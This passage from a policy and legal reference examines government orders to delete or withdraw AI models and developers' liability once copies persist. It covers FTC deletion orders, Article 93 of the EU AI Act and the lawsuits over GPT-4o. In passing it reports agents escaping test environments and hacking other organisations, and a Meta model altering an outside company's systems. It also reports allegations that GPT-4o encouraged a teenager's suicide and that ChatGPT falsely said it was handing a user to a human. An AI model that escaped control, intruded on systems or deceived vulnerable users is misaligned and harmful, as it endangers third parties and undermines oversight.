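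## Deletion orders and withdrawal powers: precedent and public message

No government can recall every copy of Kimi K3 or make Moonshot delete the answers it has saved. A government may still order a company to withdraw or delete a model to remove the profit from breaking the law, warn other developers, or tell the public that a practice is unacceptable. An order can serve these purposes even if the model's capabilities persist. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models for such reasons since 2019.

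### Deleting models built on improperly obtained data

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them, and for most users it switched face recognition on without asking. According to the FTC, the company also took millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets, and used the combined data to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. It promised to delete users' photos when they closed their accounts, but kept them.

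Under a settlement announced in January 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, and every face recognition model it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, the FTC obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app had unlawfully collected children's data.

*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces these orders back to the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that trained ad-targeting algorithms on Facebook users' data. Before that case, the FTC had let companies keep what they built. When it fined Google in 2019 for collecting children's data on YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that Google would keep an algorithm the data had improved. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* quotes Chopra's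 view that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete its face recognition models to deny the company the gain from them and to deter others. The order wasn't meant to eliminate face recognition, so it didn't fail just because many other companies sold the technology afterward.

If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept most of what it wanted from them. The law professor Tiffany Li, in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), calls the imprint that data leaves in a trained model an "algorithmic shadow". Wilf-Townsend explains that this shadow can cause further harm. Google researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word, and a model can also be used to guess the health or politics of people whose data it never contained.

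Deleting a model removes what it learned from the data from one company's computers. If the company has already published the weights, that information remains in every downloaded copy, and some of it may pass to models that others distill. The FTC's usual wording covers anything derived "in whole or in part" from the data, which could include a distilled model that the same company holds, but it does not bind other people who have copies.

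### When deletion deters and when it goes too far

A rough model shows how well deletion deters. Let *V* be everything a company expects to earn from a model, *g* the part of *V* that depends on unlawful data, *p* the chance that a regulator orders deletion, and *e* the share of *V* the company has already earned by then. If there is no fine and the company can't quickly build a lawful replacement, using the data still pays when

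*g* / *V* > *p* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the chance of a deletion order is one half, and the order comes when the company has earned 40% of what the model would earn in total. The expected loss from deletion is then 30% of that total. A company whose model depends entirely on unlawful data still expects to profit from breaking the law, so deletion needs a fine alongside it. If the data adds only 2% to the model's value, the expected loss is fifteen times the gain. Deletion is therefore a stronger deterrent when the unlawful data adds less to the model's value.

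This is also Wilf-Townsend's main objection. He calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a small amount of unlawful data could force a company to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. He thinks the FTC's own cases have been plausibly proportionate, but worries about private lawsuits in which one small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, who would be harmed by the deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

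The FTC has continued to use the remedy, including against the camera maker Ring in 2023 and against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025. These later cases don't establish whether the earlier orders deterred other companies. Some of the conduct may have begun before those orders, and nobody has counted the companies that asked for consent because of the Everalbum order.

### What Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows

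FTC deletion orders punish companies for how they obtained their data, whereas the European Commission can act on the risks a model poses even if its developer trained it lawfully. *Article 93* of the AI Act lets the Commission, where it considers this necessary and appropriate, request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

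*Article 3* of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not for the models inside them. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which includes the 2026 amendments, still has this gap. The table applies the definitions to models by analogy.

| Measure | Meaning for an AI system | Likely effect on a hosted model | Likely effect on an open-weight model |
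|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The Act gives no definition | The provider blocks some users or features in the EU | The developer limits downloads from the EU |
| Withdrawal | Stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market | The provider stops offering it to new customers | The developer closes its download page |
| Recall | Getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that deployers already have | The provider switches it off for existing customers | The developer asks holders to stop using their copies |

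Both definitions cover any measure "aiming" at the result, so a measure can count as a recall even if some copies survive. The Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of a deployer. Read literally, the definition of recall would not cover a hobbyist with a saved copy, although a company that ran the same file would be a deployer.

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes technical talks with providers as the first choice and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. If a provider offers to reduce a risk during a formal dialogue under Article 93, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The power to order a withdrawal may therefore have most of its effect without being used, because both sides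 know a withdrawal will follow if talks fail.

No withdrawal or recall under Article 93 is publicly known so far. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission's AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 providers in late August. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said publicly that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

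In October, the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was still assessing the answers on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Withdrawal would also be an odd remedy, because taking a model off the market does not stop its developer from testing it in-house.

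Staffing may limit what the Commission can do. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030.

### How one withdrawal affects the next

A first withdrawal shows that a power exists and that officials will use it. The FTC's deletion orders set this kind of precedent. The agency reused much of the wording of its Cambridge Analytica order in later settlements. Texas then sought model deletion in a case against Meta, and the *New York Times* asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that contain the newspaper's articles.

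These settlements are precedent only in a loose sense, because no judge had to decide whether the FTC may order deletion. Wilf-Townsend knew of no court ruling on the remedy in 2025. The FTC's authority is open to dispute because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the agency could not use one of its main powers to make companies hand over past profits. According to Jotwell's review of his article, Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion may survive that ruling because it concerns future conduct rather than money. A company with more to lose than Everalbum might well challenge a deletion order in court.

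The first withdrawal would also help set the procedure, including how much evidence the Commission publishes and how long customers have to move. The Commission has detailed rules for evaluating models and imposing fines, but the scope of the implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not mention Article 93. Providers would still have the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These require an authority to state its exact grounds and, except in urgent cases, give the company at least ten working days to respond.

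Britain has not yet reached this stage. In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in the country's AI regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

The largest effect of precedent is probably on what developers expect. Suppose a developer could add a safeguard at cost *c*, and that losing its model would cost it *D*. Let *x* be the chance of a forced withdrawal without the safeguard and *y* the chance with it. Fear of withdrawal justifies the safeguard when

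(*x* − *y*) × *D* > *c*

If *D* is $100 million and *c* is $10 million, a safeguard that cuts the chance of withdrawal from 30% to 5% is worth $25 million, and the developer adds it. If the safeguard cuts the chance only to 25%, it is worth $5 million, and the developer skips it. Careful developers face a greater threat of withdrawal in the second case but have less reason to be careful, because their incentive depends on how much the safeguard lowers that threat.

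### The Fable 5 order as a bad precedent

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 could have taught developers the wrong lesson. With no published tests and officials complaining about Anthropic's attitude, a rival developer could reasonably conclude that avoiding a similar order depended as much on good relations with the White House as on good safeguards, and spend its money accordingly.

In the government's defense, publishing the details of a jailbreak can help attackers, so officials sometimes have good reason to keep evidence secret. The order also won concessions from Anthropic. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the government's later review scheme "voluntary in name only", because any company that refuses to take part has to fear export controls.

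Companies can obey officials without making their models safer. The government could have kept the technique secret and still published a short statement of which ability worried it, which independent testers had confirmed the problem, and what Anthropic had to fix. Other developers could then have checked their own models for the same fault. Without that statement, they learned that the government could take a model away within hours, but not how to prevent this from happening to them.

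Customers also learn from a withdrawal. Cornelißen cites the Fable 5 shutdown in advising European software teams to build their systems so that they can switch models by changing a setting, and to rehearse a move to a second provider or a model they run themselves. This is sensible advice, and it will raise the substitution rate *s* next time. Harmful users can make the same preparations. A government that uses its power often, or for poor reasons, may therefore achieve less with each withdrawal.

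### Whether the rules favour open copies

Some of those customers will prepare by moving to open-weight models, which no provider can switch off. If a regulator can shut down a hosted model but can't recover a published one, developers may also publish their weights to guard against withdrawal. A rule meant to reduce risk could then encourage developers to release models in the form that is hardest to control.

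The American review scheme appears to make this problem worse by leaving out open-weight models. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version. He argues that it would make no sense to exempt that version from testing just because anyone could download it.

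MacCarthy defends testing and bans for open models against the usual objections that testing is pointless because people can remove the safeguards, and that bans stop only the law-abiding. He says governments ban guns and child abuse images although criminals still get them. He adds that most people would look for a banned model on a site such as Hugging Face or run it on rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach.

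MacCarthy's point about servers is strong for a model the size of Kimi K3 but weak for one that fits on a laptop. His comparison with guns is less helpful because guns can't be copied for free. Child abuse images are a closer match because they are files, but they have no legitimate use to protect, and police in nearly every country will pursue them. A useful model has millions of honest users and may be legal in a neighbouring country. MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosts are the main difficulty and proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared dangers.

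The EU defines a general-purpose model without regard to how its developer releases it, so the powers in Article 93 cover open-weight models too. Recall will always work better on hosted models, but fines can make up some of the difference because they cost the developer just as much whether or not copies survive. The FTC's deletion orders follow the same logic. Regulators can also compensate by concentrating on the period before release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice already emphasises safeguards before release.

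### Whether a law's message matters

Some supporters of withdrawing a model even when copies persist would defend the withdrawal even if it deterred no developers and stopped nobody from profiting. They might argue that a society should say it is wrong to use AI to make fake nude images of strangers, whether or not the tools survive.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known account of such reasons in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996). He argued that laws make statements as well as control conduct directly, and that these statements can change social norms. For example, police rarely enforce rules about cleaning up after dogs, but owners comply because other people now expect it and disapprove if they don't. He added that lawmakers should not enact a legal statement that has bad consequences, however noble it sounds.

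His mechanism depends on people seeing what others do, so it fits the public side of sexual deepfakes quite well. Classmates who know that a picture is illegal as well as cruel may refuse to pass it on, and the people who run a hosting site that keeps the tools online have to explain why to journalists. A message is likely to have the least effect on a man running an image model alone at home, because nobody is there to disapprove, and a withdrawal also fails to stop this private use.

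In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, argued mainly against a stronger claim than Sunstein's, that what a law expresses matters morally in itself, apart from its effects. Adler accepted that a law's message can matter through its consequences. But on his view, if two withdrawals had the same effects on everyone's conduct, welfare and rights, a difference in what they expressed could not make one better than the other.

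The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the lawyer Richard Pildes defended the opposing view the same year, arguing that a state can wrong people by expressing contempt for them, as it does with a segregation law. A woman whose picture strangers have altered might feel similarly wronged by a government that licenses the tool they used, even if a ban would not have protected her. Adler could reply that her distress and her right to equal treatment are enough to explain the wrong, without considering what the license expresses.

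An order's meaning is also hard to determine. Officials presented the Fable 5 order as a safety measure, while its critics saw an attack on the people who protect software. If an order's value lies in what it expresses, somebody has to decide which of these it expressed. Its effects are easier to investigate, and on both Sunstein's and Adler's views, a government should examine them before it defends a withdrawal as a message.

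### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

A developer that believes its model does harm might still keep it available, reasoning that customers would otherwise use a rival's model that does the same harm. Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher, examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because another scientist would otherwise take it.

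Glover separated that excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answered that claim with a story about a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total, which is still 100 beans, or one lunch.

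Glover's story of bandits who steal beans applies to developers whose models each add a little to a large risk. None of them can excuse itself because its own share is too small to notice. The story does not settle the case where another bandit would have taken exactly the same beans. For that case, Glover looked for effects that are left out of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Refusing may encourage others to refuse, and taking part may make the practice look normal or change the person who does it. A company that withdraws a model and explains why might prompt its customers to ask rivals awkward questions, or it might have no effect.

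If there are no such effects, a person can still refuse on principle. Glover discussed the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's line that a courageous person may be unable to keep a lie out of the world but can make sure that it does not enter through him. Many people find this admirable. Glover, who gave great weight to consequences, was wary of treating it as absolute, because the refusal may harm someone else. For example, if a company with good monitoring closes its chatbot and distressed users move to an unmonitored model at home, those users are worse off, even though the company plays less of a direct part in any harm.

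Glover's argument therefore supports a developer that withdraws a harmful model when the replacement is no worse, even if the immediate benefit is small. It gives less support to a government that orders the withdrawal, because the government isn't declining to take part in anything and has to justify the burden it imposes on other people.

### Whether symbolic action creates false security

Critics of symbolic withdrawals often also say that these withdrawals do harm, because people believe the problem is over and become less careful. This harm occurs only if people misjudge what the withdrawal did and then give up some protection they would otherwise have kept.

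The cases in earlier sections offer only limited evidence. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X announced limits that proved incomplete. That looks like false security, though officials may have known the limits were imperfect and accepted them. In other cases, the publicity kept up pressure for further action. Senator Blackburn complained again after Google removed Gemma from one website, and the EU banned nudification systems months after X had restricted Grok.

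Even where false security occurs, it has to be large to outweigh a useful withdrawal. If a withdrawal removes a share *k* of the harm, and complacency then increases what remains by a proportion *r*, total harm rises only when

*r* > *k* / (1 − *k*)

In the invented example near the start of this reference, a withdrawal removed 73% of misuse incidents. Complacency would have to multiply the remaining incidents by 3.7 to cancel that reduction. Harm fell by 13.5%, so an increase of about 16% in the remaining harm would cancel the benefit. False security is therefore a serious objection mainly to withdrawals that achieve little, which governments are also most tempted to defend as symbols. A government can reduce this danger with little effort by announcing which copies and substitutes remain.

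### How to tell whether a message changed anyone's conduct

To show that a message changed people's conduct, researchers need to study people who received it but could still do what they did before. Otherwise, people may have changed their conduct only because the tool stopped working.

The Grok restrictions came close to providing such a group. For several days in January 2026, at the height of the public outcry, paying subscribers could still ask Grok on X to undress people, yet the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell sharply. Shame or fear of the law might explain some of the fall, but so might unannounced safeguards or differences between subscribers' habits and those of other users. X could help settle this by publishing the subscribers' requests with names removed, because a change in what people asked for would be much better evidence than a change in what Grok produced.

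To test whether the Everalbum order changed developers' expectations, a researcher could compare companies under the FTC's jurisdiction with similar companies outside it. If the order had this effect, American app makers should have begun asking for consent, or recording which data went into which model, sooner after January 2021 than comparable firms abroad. Dated internal documents that cite the order would strengthen the case. A general rise in privacy notices wouldn't be good evidence, because many other laws and scandals could have caused it.

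The EU's ban on nudification systems offers another chance to test whether announcing a ban has an effect before it applies. It became law in July 2026 but did not apply until 2 December, so for four months companies and users knew about the rule without having to obey it. If new undressing apps or requests for nudified images fell during those months, compared with countries that had no ban coming, that would suggest the announcement itself had an effect. Users' requests would be the better test of whether the norm had changed, because companies might have been preparing to comply.

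## Liability after a withdrawal that leaves copies in use

People harmed by a model can sue its developer for damages, so developers have to consider lawsuits when they decide whether to withdraw it. The date of withdrawal affects what plaintiffs have to prove and what evidence they can use. Surviving copies complicate these lawsuits because they can harm someone long after the developer has closed its own service.

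### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with GPT-4o. They allege that the model encouraged him and drew him away from his family. Their main claims are strict product liability, which holds a company responsible for a defective product even if the company was careful, and negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

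Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* makes OpenAI's later conduct part of the case. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The family's lawyers call this an admission and accuse the company of a "deliberate decision to keep the product on the market". They also cite figures OpenAI published with GPT-5, which show that GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm safety test that used single questions but 73.5% when the test used longer conversations.

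Adam died before August 2025, so keeping GPT-4o available after that could not have caused his death. The later events matter to his parents' case mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew, and as a reason for a court to order changes. They would matter more to someone harmed between August 2025 and February 2026, who could argue that OpenAI chose to supply the model again when it brought GPT-4o back for subscribers. OpenAI has said it did this because some subscribers wanted more time to move creative work and other uses to newer models.

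Another family's case concerns a smaller withdrawal, OpenAI's reversal of the flattering April update to GPT-4o. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025, about two months after the reversal. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Alice's mother alleges that OpenAI went on updating GPT-4o until July in ways that deepened her daughter's reliance on it. If that is right, people were still using a bad version of GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

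Most of these cases are now being handled together. An order of 3 February coordinated twelve suits, including the Raines', and paused them until a judge could take charge (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, which the Raines opposed. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT ten days after the order. The cases were still at an early stage in August, when a judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

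The retirement did not stop new suits. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count thirteen in two days of October. Eight are from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Four of the others will probably join the coordinated cases. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo earlier advertising about it, and people can also sue over its successors.

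### Supplying a model after learning of a danger

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a "product" under product liability law. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles County Superior Court judge held that social media platforms were not products under that law but let negligence claims against them go ahead. If courts treated ChatGPT the same way, the plaintiffs would have to rely much more on showing that OpenAI was careless.

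Plaintiffs may also have to show physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addictive design because the state's product liability law requires such injury. A similar rule would bar claims by many GPT-4o users who suffered delusions or distress without bodily harm.

To prove negligence, a plaintiff generally has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their harm. Reasonable care depends partly on what the developer knew. A company that did not know of a fault may have acted reasonably in offering the model, but it is harder to defend keeping the same model online for three months after receiving good evidence that it endangers people.

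A woman identified as Jane Doe applies this reasoning to a single account in her suit against OpenAI. She alleges that OpenAI called her report about a user "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Her first claim in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is negligent entrustment, which means giving something to a person one should know is likely to use it dangerously.

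Withdrawing a hosted model ends this kind of liability from that point on, because the developer no longer supplies the model, but the developer can still be liable for the period before. Withdrawal has no effect on files already downloaded, for which the law on duties after a sale matters more.

### Duties to warn and recall

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published by the American Law Institute in 1998, sets out such duties. It is a summary by legal experts that courts may follow, and state laws differ. Under section 10, a seller has a duty to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so, which requires four things:

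- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A developer can easily meet these conditions for a hosted chatbot because it can show every user a notice. Meeting them is harder for downloaded weights because the developer may not know who has them. It can still post a warning on the download page, ask hosting sites to do the same, and write to companies it knows have built products on the model. A court could expect the developer to take these steps even if thousands of anonymous holders never saw the warning.

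Section 11 sets a narrower duty to recall, which arises only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires a recall or the seller voluntarily undertakes one. The seller is then liable only if it fails to act reasonably in carrying out the recall. Closing a website probably isn't an undertaking to recover downloaded copies. Promising to have every copy deleted comes much closer to one, so a developer should not promise more than it can do.

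Some states go further. California's standard jury instructions allow plaintiffs to claim that a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled a product, even if no one ordered or promised a recall. A developer could recall open weights only by asking holders to delete or replace them, and a jury would have to decide whether the developer had tried hard enough.

Plaintiffs also argue that a company that takes on a protective task must carry it out carefully. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes a claim on this basis, called negligent undertaking. In another case McGuireWoods (2025) describes, parents allege that ChatGPT told their son it was handing him over to a human when it wasn't. A partial withdrawal could lead to similar claims if a developer told the public that a dangerous model was gone while its partners were still serving it.

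### When a withdrawal can be evidence of fault

A developer may worry that a jury will treat withdrawal as an admission of fault. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use that measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect, or the need for a warning. The rule exists mainly to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

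The court may still admit evidence of the measure for another purpose. If a developer denies that it controlled a model, the plaintiff can point out that the developer switched it off. If the developer claims that nothing safer was feasible, the plaintiff can show that the developer introduced a safer version a month later. A developer can often keep this evidence out by not disputing control or feasibility. The plaintiff may also use the measure to challenge a witness's credibility.

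The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in question, so it does not protect a March withdrawal in a case about an April injury. It also covers only measures, not everything a company says or finds out. Many federal courts admit internal investigations and tests carried out after an accident, even when they exclude the repair that followed. A federal court might therefore admit a figure such as GPT-4o's 73.5% while excluding the decision to retire the model.

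Rule 407 does not govern the coordinated GPT-4o cases, because they are in a California state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a related federal case is going ahead separately, and Rule 407 would apply there. California's own rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, bars the use of later safety measures to prove negligence or culpable conduct. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that the section does not apply to strict liability. The jury in that case was allowed to hear that the manufacturer had changed the metal in a gearbox after an accident.

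The Raines and the other California plaintiffs may therefore be able to use GPT-4o's retirement to support their strict liability claims but not to prove negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims would fail and the retirement would become much harder to use against OpenAI. The April reversal happened before Alice Carrier's death, so under either rule her mother can cite it as evidence that OpenAI already knew the model could be too agreeable.

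### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985 for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the older rules still cover GPT-4o as OpenAI released it in 2024. The new directive makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence when a defective product causes death, injury or certain other losses. Injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, which would help people harmed in the ways the GPT-4o plaintiffs describe.

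The directive avoids the American argument over whether software is a product by expressly including it. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, mention AI systems and say that software counts whether it runs on the user's device or reaches them through the cloud. They also exclude information alone, such as the contents of an e-book. A hosted chatbot is therefore covered, but a court may need to decide whether a file of weights alone is software or only a component of it.

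Under the old rules, a manufacturer could generally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of a safety update, provided that cause is still within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which the developer of a hosted model clearly has until the service closes. It is uncertain whether being able to publish a corrected version counts as control over weights that users have already downloaded.

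Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall or other safety intervention by the authorities or the company. The American rule, by contrast, is meant to keep such evidence out of decisions about fault. According to the recitals, an intervention does not by itself create a presumption of a defect, and the directive provides that a product isn't defective merely because a better one later exists. A developer that replaces an old model with an improved one has therefore not conceded that the old one was defective.

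The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a small model would probably qualify for this exemption. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service has a much weaker case, and so does one that asks for personal data in return. Many open-weight models may also not count as open-source because their developers restrict use or don't share the code. A business that builds an exempt model into a commercial product can be liable for the model's defects, but the person who gave the model away cannot.

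### One withdrawal and two injured users

A hypothetical developer releases a model in January 2027, both as a chatbot on its website and as free weights. On 1 February, a doctor sends the company good evidence that the model sometimes generates advice to stop taking prescribed heart medicine. The company closes the chatbot and the download page on 1 March, going further than Google did when it removed Gemma from one website.

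Anna follows the chatbot's advice on 20 February and has a heart attack. In April, Ben follows similar advice from a health app and has one too. The app's maker had downloaded the weights in January, then retrained the model to sound more confident and to stop telling people to see a doctor.

| Issue | Anna: hosted chatbot, February | Ben: altered copy, April |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in the original model | Withdrawal makes no difference | Withdrawal makes no difference, but Ben must show that the original defect contributed |
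| Supply after learning of the danger | Strong claim, since the company knew for 19 days | Weak claim, since the app maker downloaded the model before the company knew |
| Failure to warn | Strong claim, since a notice in the chat would have reached her | Depends on whether the company could reach the app maker, and whether the app maker would have acted |
| Failure to recall | Adds little, since the company could simply switch the chatbot off | Weak under section 11, possible in California |
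| Withdrawal as proof of fault in a US federal court | Rule 407 bars it | Rule 407 does not bar it, because the withdrawal came before his injury |
| Manufacturer's control under the EU directive | Clear | Doubtful, and the app maker may count as a manufacturer |

The withdrawal neither helps nor harms Anna. If the company had acted on 2 February, she would not have received the advice and the company would not face her claim. Her evidence should be fairly good, because the company should have records of what the chatbot told her. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve those records and the model. Regulators who order a model's deletion should therefore allow a secure copy to be kept as evidence.

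The company is in a better position against Ben, but closing the chatbot is not the reason, because he never used it. Closing the download page might have protected the company from a claim by someone who would otherwise have downloaded the model later. Ben's best claims concern the original defect and the company's silence between 1 February and his injury. If the company closed the service without explaining why, the app maker may not have known there was anything to fix.

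Causation is difficult because two parties shaped the answer Ben received. In the American case, the Raines allege that GPT-4o reached Adam exactly as OpenAI had supplied it. Ben can't say that. He could ask an expert to put the same questions to both versions many times. If the original gives the dangerous advice in a share *p*₀ of conversations and the altered model in a larger share *p*₁, and the alteration only added bad answers, then the share of bad answers that the original defect explains is roughly

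*p*₀ / *p*₁

If the shares are 2% and 10%, the original defect accounts for about a fifth of the bad answers, and Ben would struggle to show that it probably caused his. If they are 6% and 10%, it accounts for three-fifths. A court need not follow this arithmetic. California courts ask whether a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, and a harm can have more than one such factor. But without a test like this, both sides would mostly be guessing, and the test can't be run if the app maker has deleted its version.

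The developer would also argue that it could not foresee what the app maker would do. OpenAI similarly argues, in a case about a shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. An open-weight developer can see even less of what users do. But people often alter open-weight models, so the developer would find it hard to claim that it could not foresee alteration in general.

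Ben may do better in Europe. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer, so Ben could sue the app maker without disentangling the two versions. He could also sue the developer if the original defect contributed. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules would still help Ben little if the app maker is bankrupt or anonymous and the developer gave the model away outside commercial activity.

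### Whether liability speeds up or delays withdrawal

Withdrawal limits future claims but may make existing ones harder to defend. Let *C* be the total value of existing claims, Δ the amount by which withdrawal raises the chance of losing them, and *n* the expected monthly cost of the new claims it would prevent. For a developer that would otherwise keep the model for *m* more months, withdrawing now reduces its legal costs when

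*m* × *n* > Δ × *C*

If a developer faces existing claims worth $200 million and withdrawing the model raises its chance of losing them by five percentage points, the expected cost of withdrawal is $10 million. If withdrawal prevents $4 million of new claims a month, the developer recovers that cost in two and a half months. But if surviving copies would still lead to half of those claims, the developer saves only $2 million a month and needs five months. Withdrawal is therefore less attractive when copies remain in use and the developer is still liable for them. This calculation leaves out lost revenue, which usually gives the developer another reason to wait.

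Rule 407 reduces Δ, and so encourages earlier withdrawal. The California court in *Ault* thought that large manufacturers hardly needed this encouragement, because leaving a dangerous product unchanged would lead to more injuries and lawsuits. That is persuasive for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, where *n* is large, but less so for an old model with few remaining users and several expensive lawsuits pending, roughly GPT-4o's situation by early 2026.

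OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for more than five months after the Raines sued. No public evidence shows that it delayed the withdrawal for fear of seeming to admit fault, and protests from attached users are enough to explain the delay. OpenAI's retirement notice did not mention harm, but journalists still linked the retirement to harm, as in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

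On balance, liability probably encourages a developer to withdraw a widely used hosted model soon after learning of a serious danger, because each month of delay brings new claims with better evidence that the developer knew. Its worst effect may be that developers who fear admitting fault have a reason to call the withdrawal routine, when people who hold copies need to know what is wrong with the model. Rule 407 helps a little because it protects later warnings as well as withdrawals, but only in cases about people harmed before the warning. In cases about people harmed afterwards, a clear warning is some of the best evidence that the developer acted responsibly.
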